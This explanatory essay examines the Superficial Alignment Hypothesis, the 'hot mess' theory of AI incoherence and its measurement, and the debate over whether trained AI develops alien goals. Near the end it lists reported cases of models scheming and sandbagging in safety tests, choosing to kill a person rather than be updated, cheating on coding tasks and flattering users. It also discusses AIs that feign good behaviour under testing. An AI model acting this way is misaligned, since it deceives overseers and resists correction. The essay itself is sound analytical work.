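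The comparison between the two copies is the most informative, because they differed only in their fine-tuning. It shows that a small, carefully chosen dataset can beat one 52 times larger. But it doesn't show that the model learnt only style, since a model that picked up new skills quickly could also do well after 1,000 examples. The test prompts were mostly open-ended requests, and style strongly influences which answers people prefer for such requests.

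It is also unclear what would have counted as failure. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argued that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently", and suggested that they might be satisfied with a model that responds safely 80 per cent of the time, the rate their own model achieved on 30 sensitive prompts. That rate may be enough for a research demonstration, but few companies would accept it in a product.

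### What the critics measured

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) divides the hypothesis into three claims: that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pre-training; that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities; and that a few examples saturate performance on a task, so that more bring no further gain. This version is stronger than the original, which was worded with "almost entirely" instead of "entirely" and "sufficiently tune" instead of "saturate".

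They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require several facts. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. This is good evidence against the idea that accuracy levels off early, but it doesn't contradict a claim that 1,000 examples are enough for some purpose.

Their most damaging result concerns how Zhou and colleagues had measured success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared the answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24 per cent. Evidently, a model can get a higher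 preference score for a chatty style than for correct answers. On the questions that required several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They took this as a sign that post-training improves reasoning, but acknowledged that the model might be learning to apply reasoning it already had. Counting errors cannot rule out this second explanation, which is the one supporters of the hypothesis believe.

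Another of their experiments partly supports each side. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. The pre-trained model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly. A copy fine-tuned to combine facts, on data with no news in it, answered 32 per cent correctly, so it must have been making better use of what it already knew or could guess. When they then taught models about the events, the copy that had already been fine-tuned learnt and used the new facts more effectively. This refutes the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, but not the claim that "almost entirely" all of it does, because the new facts covered only a hundred events.

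*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defined superficial knowledge differently, as knowledge a model can acquire by changing only its output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of several pre-trained models and trained the output layer to imitate the post-trained versions. With Llama-2, this removed unsafe and toxic answers on their tests as completely as full alignment had. It recovered an average of 58 per cent of the improvement in mathematics and 78 per cent of the improvement on TruthfulQA. In one example, the altered model set out a bakery bill in neat steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues concluded that much of alignment is superficial, but not the part that involves reasoning.

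Some of the disagreement is only about the word "superficial". In the Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert accepts that post-training mostly draws out what is already in the model, much as a good Formula 1 team can make a new car much faster during the season without replacing the chassis or engine. But he calls the hypothesis wrong, because a model trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on many other tests. For him, a change with such large effects isn't superficial, however little data it took.

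### Three kinds of evidence in one unit

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, set out to replace the loose wording with something measurable. They found three views in the literature of why adapting a model to a task is superficial:

- **Data:** a few examples are enough, as in LIMA.
- **Parameters:** developers need to change only a few of the model's parameters. In an extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters to 91 per cent on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes.
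- **Inference control:** a good prompt is enough, with no change to the parameters. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that a system prompt and three fixed examples made some strong pre-trained models better assistants than their fine-tuned versions.

Nobody can say whether 1,000 examples are more or less than 13 parameters, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert everything to the length of a computer program. They describe a *task* by its possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring the output. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems and a correct answer scores 1. A program's score is its average over the inputs. They then define *task complexity* in two versions:

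C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, if the program may also use a model with parameters θ

The model doesn't count towards the length in the second version. A program that solved 90 per cent of school mathematics problems without a model would need its own way of interpreting English, so it would presumably be very long. With a model, a few lines of code and some worked examples might be enough. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

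A model can never increase the complexity of a task, because a program can ignore the model. Claiming only that models make tasks simpler would therefore be close to a tautology. The hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks and at a fairly high score δ, C(T, δ) is high but C(T, δ | θ) is below some small budget b.

The researchers looked for short programs by building one kind for each view. Some programs contain a prompt. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them every time they run. The rest contain a small set of extra parameters, mostly stored at 16 bits each. The model itself compresses the prompts and examples, so text it predicts well adds very little to a program's length. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, one at 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one at 0.001 takes about 10 bits.

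### What short programs achieved

The team used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "use only lowercase". With no adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. These are some of the results with adaptation:

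| Pre-trained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | Mathematics | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | Mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Mathematics | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
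| Olmo3 7B | Instructions | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |

The 4,358-bit result strongly supports the idea behind the hypothesis. Half a kilobyte is far too little to hold the grammar of English and the rules of arithmetic, so nearly everything the program needed must have been in the model or in the standard software that ran it. Prompts generally worked best for very short programs, stored examples for medium-length ones, and extra parameters for the longest. Further gains also took many more bits. For Olmo3 32B, the last six percentage points in the table took about 275 times as many bits as the entire shorter program.

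The researchers also compared versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B from different points in training. With random parameters, Olmo3 7B never scored above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K with any program they tried. With the pre-trained parameters it reached 67.6 per cent, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

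This fits the hypothesis well, but there are two complications. First, the paper notes that the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which may partly explain why the finished models needed so little help. Second, developers no longer go straight from pre-training to post-training. SmolLM3's developers trained it on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and another 3.2 trillion in later stages, often called *mid-training*, before post-training it on 37.5 billion. The "pre-trained" version in the comparison seems to come from the end of the first stage, so some of the change could be due to mid-training.

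### What an upper bound can show

No general method can find the shortest program for a task, because task complexity is uncomputable. Every length in the table is therefore an upper bound, and a shorter program might exist.

Some of the bounds are probably very loose. The 50-billion-bit program for SmolLM3 is about as long as a complete new set of parameters for the model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their whole mathematics training set at about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training exactly could in principle rebuild the same parameters while being less than a thousandth as long.

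The test is also one-sided because it yields only upper bounds. Finding a short program proves that a model can be adapted with little added information, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't. Claims of the form "models can do X" have the same weakness. A short program can be ruled out only when the task requires information the model could not have. For example, a list of 10,000 random four-digit codes chosen after training contains about 133,000 bits, and for nearly every such list, no program much shorter than that could reproduce it, with or without a model. Such cases don't contradict the hypothesis, which is only about "many" tasks.

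The very short lengths also depend on what is counted. The researchers count the Python script but not any Python libraries. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole solution in a library, and say they didn't. For the prompt-based programs, the script takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was one of these, only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, were left for the compressed prompt. Changing the programming language alters every task's complexity by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed 4,000 bits. Such a change might erase a difference between 4,000 and 8,000 bits, but not one between half a kilobyte and several gigabytes.

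A larger gap is that nobody has measured C(T, δ), the complexity of a task without a model. A program containing all of Olmo3 32B, about 512 billion bits, and the short adaptation would reach 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, so the complexity of reaching that score is at most roughly 512 billion bits and could be far lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that without this figure they cannot measure how much information a model contains about a task. Instead, they compare the terabytes of text the models saw in pre-training with the size of the adaptations, which for most tasks is megabytes at the best scores. That comparison is suggestive, but it sets uncompressed text against compressed programs.

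### Where to put the thresholds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not choose values for b and δ because they see no principled way to do so. Instead, they publish the whole trade-off between program length and score, which is more informative than a single verdict. But this leaves the hypothesis without a condition for failure. With a budget of 10,000 bits and a target of 70 per cent on GSM8K, Olmo3 32B passes, but the researchers found no program of any length that gets the pre-trained Olmo3 7B to 70 per cent. With 10 million bits and a target of 60 per cent, both Olmo3 models pass and SmolLM3 does not. A supporter and a critic could each pick reasonable thresholds after seeing the results and reach opposite conclusions.

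"Many tasks" has the same problem, since three tasks that researchers have studied for years are a small and possibly favourable sample. Someone could easily improve on this by listing 50 tasks that people pay for, fixing b and δ for each, and predicting that a newly released pre-trained model will pass on at least 40. The rule would also have to limit the search for a short program, for example to one week and a stated amount of computation. Otherwise, supporters could answer each failure by saying that such a program must exist somewhere.

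### Whether a short program means that little was learnt

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learnt to play at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so a short program could contain them and, after enough computation, produce the trained player. Measured by program length, AlphaZero would have learnt almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues consider plainly wrong. Program length doesn't include how long a program runs, and computation alone can produce a great deal of structure.

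The same objection applies to language models. A short program could make up a million arithmetic problems, calculate the answers in Python and train the model on them. If the model became excellent at arithmetic, the change would count as superficial under the formal definition, although most people would say the model had learnt arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Morris and colleagues found their 26-byte update with reinforcement learning, and they report that fine-tuning on examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The size of an update therefore depends on the training method as well as on what was already in the model.

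So a short program shows that the model needed little information from outside, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model changed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of the learning itself. They record the model's loss on each new example before it trains on that example, subtract the final model's average loss on unseen examples, and add up the differences. If the losses on four examples were 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final loss was 1 bit, the total would be 3 bits. A program would need many bits to store random labels, but their total is near zero because learning them doesn't help with new examples.

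Donoway and colleagues also show with simple models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. This weakens the data view, because a few examples can carry a lot of information. In their analysis, learning a format produces a brief effect at the start of training that is distinct from acquiring a capability. If the same holds in large language models, looking for this effect would test the original claim about style more directly than measuring program length does.

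### Whether the critics denied the formal claim

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both took the hypothesis to imply rapid saturation. The formal version does not imply this, because its target score can be lower than the best possible score. This reading is fair to Zhou and colleagues, who never wrote "saturate". The formal claim and the critics' main finding can therefore both be true. Half a kilobyte can take a model to 72 per cent, and thousands more examples can still improve it.

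Their reply to Chen and colleagues is also persuasive. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the output layer can reach, because a model might already have an ability and need only a small change in an earlier layer to use it. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B, the programs were neither short nor accurate.

But the formal claim leaves out much of what people were arguing about. It doesn't refer to style or format, so it would hold equally well if the short program supplied a new method of reasoning. It also doesn't specify whether post-training can create capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats this as the central issue, and distinguishes post-training that makes behaviours the model could already produce more likely from post-training that extends the range of behaviours it can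 produce. Fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning could do either.

The best program found for the pre-trained version of SmolLM3 scored 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, while the post-trained version scored 82.8 per cent. A critic of the hypothesis could say that post-training created the extra ability, and a supporter could say that the pre-trained version already had it and the search missed it. The supporter could prove this by finding a short program that raises the pre-trained version's score to 82.8 per cent. The critic could not prove their claim in the same way, but each serious search that failed would strengthen their case.

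## The hot mess theory: a verbal claim, its measurement and the dispute over what was measured

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the *hot mess theory*, which is that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are. Many people worry that a highly capable AI would pursue a wrong goal with complete consistency, but he doubted that it would be so consistent. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their minds, want incompatible things and sabotage their own plans. Similarly, when the language models he had observed did something unexpected, they were almost never following some other clear goal, and their mistakes often depended on small details of the prompt. If the theory is right, a very capable AI that went wrong would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to carry out a plan against humanity.

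Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to measure intelligence or coherence. Arguments about AI risk rely on the same loose words, so he asked people for their judgements. He also said that if intelligence and coherence started to rise together, it would be a warning sign of the more frightening kind of failure. The theory therefore rules out a possible result, that the two rise together, provided that people can agree on what coherence is.

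### Ranking sixty animals, people, institutions and models

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each person. Nobody did both rankings, so nobody could adjust one to suit an opinion about how intelligence and coherence are related.

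Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and found that entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This held for living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He suspected that they had understood the question differently, and described the survey as a pilot.

The question probably caused some of the disagreement, because it had three phrasings. It asked how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuit of a single fixed *utility function* (a numerical measure of what an agent wants), how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was *not* a hot mess of self-undermining behaviour. A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM's 2026 critique on the LessWrong forum, argued that these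 phrasings mix different ideas. The first two suggest an agent that wants one well-defined thing, so a thermostat ranks above Google. The third is about parts that work against each other, as when someone keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it. Someone who efficiently pursues many complicated goals would rank low on the first phrasing and high on the third.

Readers of the original essay raised a related problem in a forum discussion, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. They suspected that the participants had confused coherence with simplicity. A thirsty oak tree in a box wouldn't pull a lever to get water, but it may still seem more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. Sohl-Dickstein had considered a similar explanation, writing that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but that people understand less of crows' behaviour.

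The reader who came up with the oak tree example also noticed that the choice of institutions could produce the trend by itself. Suppose that half of all institutions are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two qualities are unrelated. If an institution needs at least one of them to become famous, only half of the intelligent institutions on a list of famous ones will be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones will be. Intelligence and coherence would then appear to conflict even though they don't. This objection is weaker for the animals, because people don't list them for their success.

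The survey is therefore evidence about how a few scientists use the word "coherent", and weak evidence about how intelligent agents behave.

### Whether incoherence would make an AI safe

The writer gwern argued in the same discussion that the ranking hardly matters, because powerful agents harm weaker ones whether or not they are coherent. Humans may be far less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about the US Congress, which the participants ranked near the bottom for coherence. If Congress had the power to achieve almost anything, it would presumably still act to protect that power.

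Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rose tenfold while the coherent fraction fell from 80 to 40 per cent, effective capability would still rise fivefold. He thought researchers could and should measure this. Until they do, even a confirmed fall in coherence wouldn't show that AI becomes less dangerous as it becomes more intelligent.

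### Turning incoherence into a fraction

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms of two kinds of error, bias and variance. A dart player whose throws all land in the same wrong place has high *bias*, and one whose throws scatter around the bullseye has high *variance*. Sohl-Dickstein predicted that when a superintelligent AI failed to do what people wanted, variance would account for most of the failure. No such AI existed when he made the prediction.

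Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of it on existing models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and they did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They had a model attempt the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, while variance measures how much the individual answers differ from their average. The team then defined *error-incoherence* as the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

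Error-incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and it approaches 1 if the errors cancel out on average. For example, two models might have these errors:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Larger | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 75% |

The larger model has a tenth of the smaller model's error, and its answers vary less. But bias has fallen much faster than variance, so error-incoherence has risen from 10 to 75 per cent. Anyone who reads "more incoherent" in the ordinary sense would misjudge the larger model. Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a fraction because they wanted to know what the remaining errors are like, however many there are.

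In statistics textbooks, variance usually comes from retraining a model on different data or from a different random start. The team instead tested finished models, so the variance came from the random choice of tokens in each answer and from changes to the prompt. Their results do not show whether two training runs would produce models with different goals.

For programming tasks, the team scored each attempt with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works. If a model passes a given test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which on a single test equals p, the pass rate. It therefore triples when a model improves from 30 to 90 per cent on that test.

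The fraction is more informative over several tests. A model that passes each of two tests half the time has an average score of 50 per cent and an error-incoherence of 50 per cent. A model that always passes one and never passes the other has the same average score, but its error-incoherence is zero. The difference matters to an engineer because trying again may help the first model but won't help the second.

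### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all available by the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified. The team also used questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

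"The Hot Mess of AI" used at least 30 answers to every question. For the science questions and MMLU, these came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each set. In a check using 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the average bias and variance settled after about 30 answers, although the values for individual questions could still change. The main results for multiple-choice questions used *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Results using the Brier score showed the same pattern.

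Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, on every kind of task and in every leading model they tested. They call this their most robust finding.

Attempts at long tasks failed in less consistent ways, which is a real finding because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. One reader of RobertM's post thought the result was trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes count as variance. But a mistake that a model repeats every time counts as bias, and with unit tests, a lower pass rate on a given test even reduces error-incoherence.

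The reason is less clear. Models tend to reason for longer about hard questions, so the cause could be difficulty rather than length. To separate the two, the team split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was almost the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

Another critic on the forum found this unconvincing. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. The team's comparison holds the question fixed but can't rule out this explanation, because the relation between an argument's length and the number of answers it can support may itself be a property of the question.

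The critic accepted that length and error-incoherence go together, which is all the main finding requires. Hägele and colleagues did not claim to have found the mechanism, and one of their other experiments is evidence against length itself being the cause. When they used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So the finding is a reason to trust an unusually long attempt less, but not a reason to limit how much models reason.

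The fraction also depends on how people use a model. The team took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same. If someone averaged 32 independent answers from the larger model in the table, its error-incoherence would fall from 75 to about 9 per cent, even though its parameters and any goals it had would be unchanged. Averaging is easy with exam questions but often impossible when an AI's actions can't be undone.

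### Larger models and mixed results

The original theory was about intelligence, so the results for model size matter more to it than the results for reasoning length. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models had lower bias and lower variance in every group. On the easiest questions, variance fell faster than bias as size increased, so error-incoherence decreased. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so error-incoherence increased.

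Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 did not follow it on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. RobertM pointed out that as the Gemma 3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. He thought several of the increases in Qwen3 looked like noise.

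The team's paper nevertheless highlighted that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this emphasis selective and at first wrote that coherence had increased with size in almost every experiment. He softened his wording after David Johnston, who defended the researchers, replied in the comments that comparisons between commercial models gave mixed results. A member of the team later argued that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings compared.

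One of those two settings was the 2023 survey, which recorded opinions. Without it, the evidence is one mixed result from language models and one clear increase from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in their public summary, and that is the fairest reading. The results count against a simple rule that larger models always fail more consistently, but they give little support to the hot mess theory as a general rule about intelligence.

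### Learning to walk downhill

For the artificial task, the team trained small networks to imitate an *optimiser*, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions, and the optimiser moved down its sides in small steps of fixed length. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learnt to predict each step as a string of digits, much as a language model predicts text. The team then ran each network from 4,096 starting points, letting it take 2,048 steps of its own from each.

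Larger networks came closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learnt the right objective before they learnt to pursue it reliably. If advanced AI learnt these in the same order, its failures would tend to come from unreliability rather than from a wrong goal.

RobertM objected that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. A small network may repeatedly get stuck on the side of the bowl even though getting there is not its goal. A member of the team answered that scaling laws found in small systems often hold for much larger ones, and expressed more trust in such measurements than in thought experiments. Johnston also thought the experiment was at least some evidence about whether the right target or the ability to reach it comes first.

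However, the experiment gave the networks little opportunity to learn a wrong goal, because every training example led towards the bottom of the same bowl. Johnston mentioned a video game in which an agent had learnt to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. A fairer test of whether networks learn goals or abilities first would include training data that a wrong goal also fits, as in that game.

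The variance is different too. The networks always produced their most probable output, so their variance seems to come from the different starting points, whereas in the language-model experiments it came from repeated attempts at the same question. Both measures are called error-incoherence, but an increase in one does not replicate an increase in the other.

The team also offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that its current state determines what it is likely to do next. Very few possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replied, with an argument written by Claude, that very few produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. A member of the team agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. But if the argument applies equally to every property,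 it can't show that consistent pursuit of a goal will be harder to achieve than grammar.

### The ordinary meaning of the word

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) ridiculed several bad habits in his field, including what he called "wishful mnemonics". This meant giving part of a program a name such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that it did what people mean by the word (Envisioning, *Wishful Mnemonics*). Readers could then mistake a fact about the program for a fact about understanding.

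A reader of RobertM's post thought that "incoherence" repeated this mistake. The team had defined a fraction, named it after a familiar human failing, and then drawn conclusions about the failing from experiments on the fraction. This is a problem of construct validity, and it can lead to overestimating or underestimating the failing.

Suppose a model has one consistent aim, to sabotage a company's software without anyone noticing. If it planted a different fault each time, its code would fail different tests on different attempts, and its error-incoherence would be high even though it was pursuing a single goal. Another model that had learnt the wrong date for a battle and gave it every time would have zero error-incoherence on that question without pursuing anything. RobertM made this second point with the example of a broken program that always gives the same answer. A member of the team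 agreed that such a program would count as perfectly coherent, and Johnston replied that nobody was using the measure to study such simple systems.

Johnston gave the best argument for the measure. Many people who fear that an AI will have alien goals expect its abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. If they are right, the AI would know how to get what it wanted and have little reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. If it failed mainly because it was confused, there would be no reason to expect consistency. High variance and low bias would therefore be evidence against their theory.

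This likelihood argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much more likely the result is under one theory than the other. An AI with a hidden goal might have no reason to pursue it in a science exam. It would then get most answers right and make ordinary mistakes on the rest, just like an AI without a hidden goal, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Johnston thought a fair summary would call the experiments "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

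RobertM worried about an AI that behaves well during tests in order to deceive its developers. A member of the team replied that such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is right if the test includes the harmful outcome, but if the AI waits until after the test to cause harm, there is no harmful error to divide into bias and variance.

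RobertM also imagined an AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. The reply was that this would be a better position, because any goal the AI had not been trained to pursue would differ between copies and over time. But the researchers measured variation in answers and test results, and they would need further evidence to show that goals vary too.

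Another reader observed that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and a novelist may want a different suggestion from every attempt. The measure needs a task with a known right answer, so it can't be applied to these cases without a new definition of error. Hägele and colleagues describe a similar limit for open-ended goals and hidden objectives. On open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers differed from one another.

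### Concessions and revisions

One of the researchers soon conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same reply, the researcher listed two other meanings that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The choice of meaning affects the conclusion, because larger models generally made fewer errors in these experiments and so became more coherent in the first of these two senses.

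The team then revised both the paper and the public summary. An earlier abstract, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists under *The Hot Mess of AI*, says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised version says that the models' failures become more incoherent, and it replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

The researchers changed a heading in the summary from the claim that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" to the claim that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. They had first described their results as "evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents, and they changed this to "a piece of evidence". They also added a paragraph about the limits of their method. One of them apologised for the summary, saying they had written it much more hastily than the paper even though more people would read it.

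These changes correct the description of the measurements more than the conclusions. The revised abstract still suggests that future AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The summary still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", although a consistent error may simply come from ignorance. The team also still defends the paper, particularly the finding about length and the use of present error patterns to predict how superintelligent systems will fail.

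The paper gives a good reason for caution about that prediction. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people wanted. They believe their tasks had hardly any error of the second kind, because exam answers and unit tests are clear targets. They worry that when developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, this second kind of error will come to dominate as models improve, because greater ability removes the other errors but not this one. A very capable AI would then fail consistently, by doing what its developers had mistakenly trained it to do. The team therefore recommends more research on mistakes in choosing training objectives.

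### Which claim the experiments tested

The experiments tested whether a model's errors become less repeatable as it reasons for longer, and the results support this for the models and tasks of 2025. They also tested whether larger models make less repeatable errors, and the answer depended on the task. Both questions are useful to anyone deciding whether to run a model several times or check an unusually long answer.

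The experiments did not test the 2023 essay's claim that more intelligent agents pursue goals less consistently. To test it, researchers would first have to show that their measure can detect a goal. They could train one model to pursue a hidden aim by varied means and make another merely unreliable, with about the same number of errors. If error-incoherence were clearly lower in the model with the aim, researchers could reasonably treat low error-incoherence as a sign of goal pursuit in models whose aims are unknown. If the two models scored about the same, researchers would need a different measure, perhaps one based on what an AI's failures have in common rather than how often it repeats them.

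## The argument that AI trained by present methods will have alien goals: is it unfalsifiable?

The hot mess theory was partly a response to people who expect a very capable AI to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The best-known recent argument for this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

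Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training adjusts a model until its outputs score well, but that many different goals could produce the same outputs. An AI that wants to help people would score well, but so would one that wants something else and has learnt that helping raises its score. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans did that fairly well for a long time, then invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's goals will likewise have no simple relation to what its developers rewarded. They expect these goals to be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to differ from what people want. In their view, the difference might hardly show while the AI was weak, but once it was powerful, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, and nobody could stop it or retrain it.

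Yudkowsky and Soares also point to present systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they claim that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Ordinary conversations can't reveal this, so they look at unusual ones and list six cases:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and hid its abilities in safety tests.
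- In a scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models chose to kill a person, or acted out that choice, rather than suffer an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

They find the last case especially revealing because a model will readily explain that encouraging a delusion is harmful, yet do it anyway.

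### The charge against the theory

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for a theory of training that has passed some test on present systems, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI. They wrote the essay for the website of their company, Mechanize, to answer people who say the company's work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

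Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated past evidence. They say neither man expected AI with today's command of language to be so easy to make friendly, yet when such AI arrived, both said their theory had always allowed for it. If so, this is accommodation, with the theory reinterpreted to fit the facts each time they changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues' third complaint is that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour this way. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

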